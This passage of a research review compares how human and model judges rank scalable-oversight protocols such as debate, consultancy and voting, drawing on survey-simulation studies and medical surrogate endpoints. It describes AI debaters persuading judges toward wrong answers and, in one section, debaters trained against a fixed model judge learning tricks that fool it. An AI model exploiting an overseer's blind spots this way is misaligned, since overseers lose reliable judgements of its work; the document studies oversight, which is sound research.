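The intervals are simple approximations that ignore the influence of people in the same discussion on one another. Deliberation differs by two ranks and the two kinds of debate by one each, so the squared differences add up to 6:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 6 / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.83

This correlation is high but below the 0.886 needed for significance with six protocols. Someone choosing a protocol would have made the same choice with either kind of judge, since weighted voting comes first and consultancy last in both columns.

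The sizes of the differences agree much less. Weighted voting beats consultancy by 16.5 points for people and 7.3 for Claude. A straight line fitted through all six pairs has a slope of 0.38, so a difference of ten points between two protocols for people corresponds to fewer than four for Claude. A researcher relying on Claude's figures might well decide that the gain in accuracy did not justify the cost of three judges instead of one.

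The correlation is about 0.75 when the protocols are ranked by change in accuracy instead of final accuracy. Ordinary debate then rises to third place for people, behind the two kinds of voting, because its group started with such low accuracy. For Claude, it drops from fourth to fifth.

Carro and colleagues do not report these correlations, which were calculated from noisy and overlapping results. The human voting groups reuse verdicts from the debate and discussion groups, so the six human figures are not independent. Weighted voting beats simple voting by two groups out of 72. If human accuracy in deliberation had been 4.7 points lower, a little more than one standard error, it would have fallen below human accuracy in ordinary debate. The protocols would then have ranked in the same order for people and Claude, and the correlation would have been 1.

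Carro and colleagues report no item-level agreement between people and models. The only comparable figure is for the two model judges in each mixed group, who held opposite beliefs and gave the same answer in 36 per cent of groups before the debate. If people and Claude without an injected belief had judged the same items, their final accuracies imply that they could have agreed on at most 79 per cent of debates and 72 per cent of consultancies. The mixed groups would be well suited to measuring agreement, because a person and two models gave verdicts on the same debate before any of them heard from the others.

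## Protocol rankings obtained with model judges alone

The three experiments above are unusual because they include both human and model verdicts. Other claims about which protocol works best are based on model judges alone, so they apply to people only if model judges are a sound substitute for human judges.

A researcher without human judges can at least repeat the comparison with different model judges. If the ranking changes from model to model, some of the models must disagree with people, since the human ranking can match only one of the different rankings. If the ranking stays the same, the models may all agree with people, or they may all be wrong in the same way.

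### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues used four model judges in 2024: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued every case in the main comparison. Three of the nine tasks hid a text from the judge, as in the hidden-story experiment. Five "closed" tasks gave the judge and the debaters the same information and covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The last task combined text with images, and only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

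Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, although the paper's main text and its appendix disagree about whether the difference was significant on the image task. The comparison between debate and the naive baseline depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate against baseline, hidden texts | Debate against baseline, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
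| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative for closed tasks. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters it judged. This reasoning is a sensible way to choose a weak judge of a strong system, but it doesn't establish which judge resembles a person. Someone might know less chemistry than Gemma and still be better than Gemini Pro 1.5 at noticing that an argument contradicts itself.

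Debate's lead over consultancy was much more stable, but it depended on assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right, and open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer in the same way and the other has to oppose it. The chosen answer was correct for 88 per cent of the hidden-text questions, 84 per cent of the closed ones and 71 per cent of those with images. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both.

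Judges mostly accepted the open consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Model judges in the hidden-story and COVID-19 experiments also accepted consultants' claims too readily, which seems to have widened debate's lead over consultancy. That lead is the most consistent finding in the model-only evidence, and it may therefore partly reflect a weakness that models share.

The paper also reports that judges often favoured answers in a certain position, and did so more in debate than under other protocols. This would make debate look less useful than it is for a judge without this bias.

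An analysis of 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly also suggests that debate might help people more than it helped the model on the logic task. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A careful person might have followed up on that objection.

### Judges that check the critic

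*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed the forced advocacy from debate. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this protocol with open consultancy, which has a proposer but no critic, on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

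The study scores judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a class, such as "correct solutions", combines precision (how many of the solutions that the judge put in the class belong there) with recall (how many of the solutions that belong there the judge found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge that is right on 65 per cent of each class has a lower accuracy but a higher macro-F1, 0.62. Effects in macro-F1 therefore cannot be compared directly with the human effects in earlier sections, which are differences in accuracy.

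Effects in the table are in macro-F1 points, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which a review of the transcripts found that the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99 → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 → 91% |
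| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82 → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67 → 53% |

Debate had a clear benefit in only three of the five pairings, though none significantly favoured consultancy. A simpler prompt for the judge also halved the gain for the first pairing, to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. They describe this as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

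The debater and the judge both changed between pairings, so the study can't show how much of the variation came from the judge. Keeping the same debaters and changing only the judge would show this, and the judges could include people. The two conditions also suggest that the effect with human judges would depend on who those people were. A programmer could run the input that the critic says will break the code, while someone who can't program could only decide which side sounded more convincing, much as the judges in the last two pairings seem to have done.

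### Experts who may change their minds

Debate did worse than disagreement resolution in another model-judged comparison. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used questions on which two expert models had given different answers, one of them right. In debate, each expert had to defend its first answer for five turns. In disagreement resolution, the experts looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. A weaker model then read the discussion and answered the question.

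The experiment had 12 conditions, which combined three sets of expert-level questions, two pairs of experts and two judges. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of them, and in eight the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Average accuracy was 62.1 per cent with disagreement resolution and 49.2 per cent with debate. Debate also did worse than double consultancy, in which the judge reads independent arguments from both experts and average accuracy was 57.0 per cent.

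These are the averages for each judge over its six conditions, calculated from the published results:

| Protocol | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement resolution | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| Double consultancy | 59.4% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Naive baseline | 18.8% | 20.3% |

Both judges rank the protocols in the same order, but the top row is little evidence of how they judge. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Gemma's nearly identical accuracy suggests that it did much the same. The accuracy of disagreement resolution is then the share of cases in which the experts settled on the right answer, and any judge that always adopts the agreed answer will match it. A judge that always sided with the stronger expert in each pair would have scored 64.6 per cent, although a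 real judge wouldn't know which expert that was.

The ranking did not hold for stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for one pair of experts and ranked the judges on each question set by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn from a conflict that a weaker judge cannot follow.

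It is hard to predict from these results whether disagreement resolution would help human judges. Their unaided accuracy on these questions would probably be low, which suggests that it would. But they might accept agreed answers less often than the model judges, which did so 99.7 per cent of the time. Rejecting correct answers would lower their accuracy relative to the model judges, while rejecting wrong ones could raise it.

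### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy as the outcome measure. If a protocol had an AI system pick an answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would be very accurate on easy questions, because current models usually get those right, but it would not be overseeing anything.

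Their alternative is the agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI system does by arguing for the truth. Let t be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer after hearing a system argue for it, and w the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after hearing a system argue for that one:

agent score difference = ln(t) − ln(w)

If t is 0.8 and w is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The always-believing judge has t = w = 1, so it gets zero. To avoid infinite values, the reported results use squared errors instead of logarithms. The printed formula for that version simplifies to:

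agent score difference = 2 × (t − w)

When the system argues for each answer equally often, the judge gives the right answer an average probability of (t + 1 − w) / 2, which equals 0.5 plus a quarter of this score. The new measure therefore ranks protocols exactly as that average probability would. It gives a different ranking only from designs in which the system chooses its own side. The conversion also makes the results easier to read:

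| Protocol | Agent score difference | Average probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84 to 86% |
| Naive baseline | 1.24 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57 to 59% |

Debate ranked first but scored only three to five points above the baseline, while consultancy scored more than twenty points below it. Letting the judge question the adviser seems to have lowered scores greatly, since a single argument without questions did not lower them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate, though the two kinds of adviser also had different instructions.

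GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, so the benchmark doesn't test whether another model would give the same ranking. The test used 100 grade-school mathematics problems, many of which an adult could solve without help. Human judges might well have a baseline higher than 81 per cent, and an adviser would find it harder to talk them out of an answer they had worked out on paper.

### When models agree with one another

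Across these studies, debate outperforms assigned consultancy with every model judge, but it does not consistently outperform the other alternatives. The consistent advantage over assigned consultancy is stronger evidence about human judges if the models make independent errors.

Suppose that each model judge has a 70 per cent chance of preferring the same one of two protocols as people do, and that we start with no idea which protocol people prefer. If five judges err independently and all prefer debate, the probability that people also prefer it is:

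0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

If all five judges always make the same errors, the other four add nothing to the first, and the probability stays at 0.70. Model judges probably share some of their errors but not all. Developers train them on overlapping text and tune them in similar ways, and several often belong to the same model family.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined the effect of replacing one model judge with another. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, four releases of MiniMax and two other models on four sets of judgments. No model was best on all four sets. All eight Qwen3 and MiniMax models changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, though stronger judges had less of this bias. The rate was 32 per cent for the smallest Qwen3 model and 12 to 15 per cent for the MiniMax models.

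In the audit, Yang and colleagues also estimated how strongly errors correlate when the same model votes several times. On one set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, so asking the same model again adds little. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors, so mixing model families helps less than the number of judges suggests. The audit doesn't show how much less, and it gives no comparable correlation for these juries. It also covers only errors on single verdicts. Models could share many of those errors and still differ on protocol effects, or share few and still agree on them.

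Kenton and colleagues also speculated that models favour arguments from their own model family, after their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability would suggest. If so, two Gemini judges may agree on a ranking of debaters because they share that preference.

A useful set of model judges would include different families and levels of ability, with debaters from a family that none of the judges belongs to. Even then, a protocol ranking that stays the same across these judges supports a claim only about similar models. Extending the claim to people requires some evidence that people also make the errors the models share.

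### Training a model to judge as people do

Researchers can also try to make a model judge behave more like a human judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned a model judge on human verdicts and then trained debaters to win in front of a judge. Google DeepMind has also described work on training models to be better proxies for human judges. Kenton and colleagues had suggested fine-tuning judges on debates too, but their aim was to improve the models' accuracy by making up for their lack of practice.

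These aims can conflict, because a judge trained on the right answers learns to be accurate, while one trained on human verdicts has to learn people's mistakes too. Training on human verdicts makes more sense for predicting how people will do under a protocol. But it rewards the model for matching single verdicts, and the obvious test, agreement on unseen transcripts, measures the same thing. As the constructed example showed, a judge can agree with people on 90 per cent of verdicts and still rank two protocols in the wrong order. To validate a trained judge as a stand-in for people, researchers would need to compare the difference it shows between protocols with the difference human judges show, preferably using protocols that were not in its training data.

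Even a well-validated proxy may stop working once developers train debaters against it. Suppose that 2 per cent of the debaters' transcripts contain some trick, perhaps a style of false precision, that fools the model judge but not people. The judge agrees with people on 92 per cent of ordinary transcripts and on 10 per cent of those with the trick. Overall agreement is then:

0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.10 ≈ 0.90

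Training rewards whatever wins, so debaters will use the trick more often. If it spreads to 40 per cent of transcripts, agreement falls to:

0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.10 ≈ 0.59

The first figure described transcripts written by untrained debaters. Training left the judge unchanged but moved the debaters towards the cases in which it was wrong. This may also affect some protocols more than others. In debate, an opponent can expose a trick that fools the judge and has a reason to, while in consultancy nobody will. A protocol effect measured with model judges could therefore match the human one before training and become too large afterwards, or too small if the trick works best on a judge who is comparing two speakers.

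Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts imitates such training with less compute. When Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 choose the best of four arguments, the debater became more persuasive, but judges did not become significantly more accurate. Selecting from four arguments is only mild pressure towards persuasiveness, and the model choosing them was often not the judge. Months of training against one fixed judge would test its weaknesses far more thoroughly, so the developers would need new human verdicts on the trained debaters' arguments.

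### People who answer what they know and defer otherwise

*Confirmation bias* used only human judges, and it raises the question of how people decide when to trust an AI system. In its first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They could consult a model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

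People were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's answers, a significant difference (p = 0.007).

Half the participants first read arguments for both answers, a simple relative of debate. They scored 73 per cent, against 69 for the others, and the analysis found no overall benefit. When the model was wrong, however, the arguments made people significantly more accurate. A protocol of this kind therefore looks better the more often the adviser is wrong. If it raises accuracy by g points when the adviser is wrong and lowers it by l points when the adviser is right, and the adviser is wrong in a share e of cases:

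effect = e × g − (1 − e) × l

The value of e is 0.5 in assigned consultancy but was 0.25 in this experiment. A ranking from one design may not hold for the other, even with the same human judges.

Reading both arguments did not significantly change how often people were right, but it made their stated confidence less accurate. The group that read both had a worse Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities people gave (0.376 against 0.329, p = 0.006).

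In the second experiment, people checked a model's long answers by searching online, and one group also received guidance from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The guidance gave no overall advantage.

The study also re-analysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose participants had outperformed both unaided people and the model by talking to it. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests a simple strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and otherwise accept the model's answer. If k is the share of questions that a person knows, a the accuracy on those, and m the model's accuracy on the rest:

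combined accuracy = k × a + (1 − k) × m

A person who answers 30 per cent of the questions from their own knowledge, getting 95 per cent of those right, and accepts a model's answers to the rest, of which 75 per cent are right, will score about 81 per cent. The team beats the model even though nobody has evaluated an argument. *Confirmation bias* chose difficult specialist questions partly to make this strategy fail, and its participants seem to have used the strategy rarely or to little effect.

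A model judge could follow the same rule and gain nothing from it. The rule helps only if the judge knows things the adviser doesn't. People often do, from their work or daily life, but a weaker model has usually learned from much the same text as a stronger one. Suppose the adviser is also right on 95 per cent of the questions the judge knows, and on 75 per cent of all questions. Then the pair scores 75 per cent whether the judge answers those questions or defers.

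None of the model judges described here clearly followed the rule. GPT-4o-mini almost always deferred to experts who agreed, as the second half of the rule requires. The first half requires judges to keep answers they know. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse on closed tasks after a debate than without one, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost some of its right answers in the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, so both were sometimes persuaded to drop correct answers.

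Experimenters could test for this strategy by asking people and models for an answer and a confidence rating before the protocol begins, then giving both the same advice. If people keep their confident answers and give up their guesses, while models change their answers regardless of confidence, the two will respond differently to any protocol that adds an adviser. The difference would be largest on questions that people can answer and models can't, and would shrink as models learn more of what people know.

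## Simulated survey participants: predicting effects without predicting individuals

The three oversight experiments that used both people and models give only a handful of effects to compare, but social scientists have compared hundreds using survey experiments. In a survey experiment, randomly assigned groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. Several teams have had language models answer in the participants' place. The models often predict which messages will shift people's average answers most, even when they predict individual answers poorly.

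### Seventy experiments and an invented public

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. The experiments had 105,165 participants and yielded 476 treatment effects.

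GPT-4 received the design of each study, its answer scales and the profile of an invented participant, including age, education, ethnicity, gender and political party. It then simulated that person's answers. The predicted effect of a message was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions, the same calculation used for human participants.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. GPT-4 might have been reproducing published results from its training data, so the team also checked studies that were still unpublished when that data ended. The correlation was similarly high. This rules out memorization of those particular results, though the training data surely included descriptions of similar experiments.

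The team published a revised version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, in *Nature* in July 2026. It covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations were still high, but the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says the predicted effects were about twice their actual size. The German newspaper taz reports in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* that human forecasters also overestimated the effects.

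Results are less even in psychology. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects (overall differences between conditions) but only 47 per cent of the interactions (differences in an effect between groups or settings). *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives ranges of 73 to 81 per cent for main effects and 46 to 63 per cent for interactions in the same line of work. It also reports that models often showed larger effects than people, and significant effects where the original studies had found none.

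Large effects seem to be easier to reproduce. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024) tested published findings about the effects of media, and the success rate rose with the size of the original effect. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Hu and Lu predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, but were less accurate on complex social issues.

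### Person by person

None of those figures measures whether a simulated participant answers as a particular real person would. To simulate particular people, researchers build "digital twins", models that receive a great deal of information about one person and answer on that person's behalf.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created a digital twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy is one minus the difference between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

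| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model a person's five hundred answers improved accuracy by barely more than one percentage point over giving it no information about that person. The simulated twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

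Peng and colleagues summarise an earlier study of the same twins that reported an individual accuracy of 72 per cent. This was 88 per cent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers when asked again, yet the twins replicated only about half of the experimental effects. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used the newer GPT-5.4 to build twins for two experiments on opt-in and opt-out choices, and the twins' effect estimates were still substantially biased.

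In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which digital twins could reproduce average human effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated answers. Their main data came from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, who received one of 11 interventions about climate change or were in a control group. One intervention told people how many scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and another had them write a letter to a future generation. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a task in which participants worked to have trees planted, all on scales from 0 to 100.

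Li and Ji had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulate every participant from a short profile, and compared the models with two ordinary regressions. They also tried two more elaborate prompts. One showed the model the real answers of six similar people, and the other asked it to reason from the participant's values to their beliefs and then to their behaviour.

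| Method | Average error for individuals (points) | Average error for effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Models, basic prompt | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Models, six real answers | 22.8–25.0 | Higher than with the basic prompt in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Models, reasoning from values | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 |

With the basic prompt, the models predicted individuals nearly as well as the regressions did but made twice the error on effects. A researcher who then picked the prompt with the best individual predictions would have increased the error on effects. Showing Claude six real answers raised its error for the effect on tree planting from 8.4 to 44.2 points, even though the answers came from people in the same experimental condition as the person being simulated, so Claude had seen how real people answered after the intervention.

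Across countries, individual error and effect error had a rank correlation of only 0.10, probably partly because the human results were noisy. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each condition had about 80 people per country. If their answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, the measured effect in one country would have a standard error of nearly five points, and even a perfect prediction of the true effect would miss the measured one by almost four points on average. This noise may also account for most of the regressions' error. It can't explain why the models did worse than the regressions, because Li and Ji scored both against the same measurements.

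### Why an average can be easier to predict than a person

Suppose that people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that reading a message raises everyone's answer by 5. Half of the participants read it. One model knows the effect of the message but nothing about the participants, so it predicts 50 for everyone who didn't read the message and 55 for everyone who did. Its effect is exactly right. Its correlation with individual answers is:

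√[0.25 × 5² / (0.25 × 5² + 25²)] ≈ 0.10

The numerator is the variance that the message creates, and the denominator is the total variance. Another model predicts exactly what each person would have answered without the message, even for people who saw it. Its correlation with individual answers is above 0.99, but its predicted effect is zero.

People's answers differ mostly for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the conditions, so they largely cancel when the conditions are compared. With a thousand people in each condition, they contribute a standard error of only about one point to the measured effect. A model therefore needs only to predict how people typically respond to a message, which it may well have learned from the many texts in which people argue, persuade one another and report their opinions. The same cancellation allowed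 the independent judge in the constructed example to match the human condition means while disagreeing with the human judges on a third or more of the verdicts.

Cancellation does not help when the model misrepresents the treatment. Among the real participants in Li and Ji's study, belief in climate change was barely related to planting trees (a correlation of 0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers with the basic prompt, the correlation was 0.39. The model seems to have inferred what people would do partly from what they would believe.

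### The right order at twice the size

A correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, whatever its slope. If every predicted effect is twice the measured one, the correlation is 1. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore compatible with the twofold exaggeration in the *Nature* paper.

The exaggeration has several possible causes. Real participants skim messages that a model processes in full. Simulated participants also vary too little, which inflates any effect expressed in standard deviations. If the simulated standard deviation is 60 per cent of the human one, an effect of the right size in points looks 1.67 times as large as it should.

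The factor by which models exaggerate effects evidently isn't constant for judges of oversight protocols, so halving every prediction wouldn't reliably correct them. In the hidden-story experiment, halving would bring debate's lead over consultancy for the model judge close to its lead for human judges, and it would do the same for Qwen in the COVID-19 experiment. But in the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, weighted voting's lead over consultancy was less than half as large for Claude as for people, so halving would have made a serious underestimate worse.

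### What pooling does to a correlation

The 476 effects came from 70 experiments on different subjects. Some treatments hardly matter and others matter a great deal, and a model can earn a high correlation just by telling these apart. Here are invented effects, in points, for six messages in two experiments:

| Message | Human effect | Model effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, A | 1 | 4 |
| Experiment 1, B | 2 | 3 |
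| Experiment 1, C | 3 | 2 |
| Experiment 2, A | 11 | 24 |
| Experiment 2, B | 12 | 23 |
| Experiment 2, C | 13 | 22 |

The correlation is 0.97 across all six messages but −1 within each experiment, so a campaigner who used the model to choose a message would pick the worst of the three in each experiment.

Real predictions are unlikely to be so perverse, but a high pooled correlation will usually shrink among close alternatives. Let V be the variance of the human effects and E the variance of the model's errors, leaving aside any constant exaggeration. If the errors are unrelated to the effects:

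r = √[V / (V + E)]

A correlation of 0.85 implies that E is 0.38 times V. If the effects in the pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, the errors have a standard deviation of 6.2 points. For a set of similar treatments whose effects have a standard deviation of only 3 points, errors of the same size would give a correlation of √[9 / (9 + 38.4)] ≈ 0.44. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because a model's error about a subject may shift its predictions for all the treatments in an experiment by the same amount, and this shared error cancels when we compare the treatments. If half of the error variance is shared, the correlation is 0.56.

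The *Nature* paper also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many treatments at once. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of expert forecasters. A narrower range of effects could explain the drop, but according to taz, the megastudies also included field experiments, so the outcomes were of a different kind and perhaps harder to predict.

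Models' forecasts can correlate highly with measured effects even within one study. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models to forecast the findings of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The correlation depends more on how widely the effects vary than on whether they come from one study.

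Close alternatives may also be harder for a reason that the formula leaves out, which is that a model may treat two conditions as nearly the same when they differ by a few important words. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made slight wording changes that greatly changed the meaning of questions. The models' answers then diverged notably from people's, even for a model fine-tuned on psychological data.

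### From survey answers to verdicts

Averages work the same way for judges of oversight protocols as for survey participants, so researchers who tune a model judge's prompt until its verdicts match people's may repeat the mistake that Li and Ji describe. The success in predicting survey effects is harder to transfer to these judges.

A persuasive message usually moves opinion towards its own claim, so a model that expects persuasion to work will predict the direction of most effects correctly. Oversight protocols include persuasion both for and against the truth, and their effect on accuracy depends on the difference between the two. Suppose a consultant for the right answer raises the share of correct verdicts by 20 points over the naive baseline, and a consultant for the wrong answer lowers it by 15. With half of the consultants on each side, consultancy helps by (20 − 15) / 2 = 2.5 points.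 A model judge that gains the same 20 points from honest consultants but loses 25 to dishonest ones shows a loss of 2.5 points, which reverses the direction of the effect, even though predicting 25 points for a true effect of 15 would count as fairly good in a survey archive.

The model's own knowledge is also a problem when the outcome is accuracy. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong. This affects a few items in an opinion survey, but in an oversight experiment it can leave a protocol little room to improve accuracy, as in the debates about unfamiliar technologies.

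A survey participant typically reacts to a short text, but a judge also has to follow an argument through several rounds, notice which objection went unanswered and sometimes decide what to ask. The survey results are therefore evidence that models can predict how people respond to messages, but much weaker evidence that models lose track of a 900-word debate at the same points as people.

The protocols being compared are few and similar, since in debate, consultancy and their variants a judge reads arguments about one question. The pooled correlation of 0.85 is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would rank them.

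## Surrogate endpoints in medicine: when a good predictor misjudges a treatment

Medical researchers used stand-in measurements long before survey researchers used simulated participants. A trial that waits for patients to die or go blind can take years and need thousands of people, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a surrogate endpoint, and the outcome that matters to patients the true endpoint. A surrogate may predict very well which patients will do badly and still mislead researchers about a treatment's effect on the true endpoint.

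### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and American regulators approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had yet tested whether they prevented deaths.

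The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was that trial. It randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, giving some the drug and others a placebo. Everyone in the drug group had therefore already responded well, as far as the surrogate could tell. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early, after 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the final counts after an average of ten months:

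| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and 27 of the 37 additional deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups. A trial that recorded only extra beats and non-fatal events would have made the drugs look effective and safe.

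Echt and colleagues could not explain the deaths. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes them to scarred heart muscle and a poor blood supply. It also argues that guidelines should not have extended the warning to related drugs and other heart conditions without relevant data. A second trial, CAST-II, continued testing moricizine, which also raised the risk of death.

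The link between extra heartbeats and death was real, but it came from comparing different patients. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe the drugs needed to know what would happen to the same patient with and without them.

### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment difference in that measure is also a valid test for a difference in the true endpoint. To meet the definition, the surrogate has to "capture" the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true endpoint:

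P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A valid surrogate must predict the outcome, which is the easier condition to meet. It must also capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment does not improve our prediction. Extra heartbeats met the first condition because they predicted death. If they had also met the second, the treated patients would have died less often, because they had fewer extra heartbeats.

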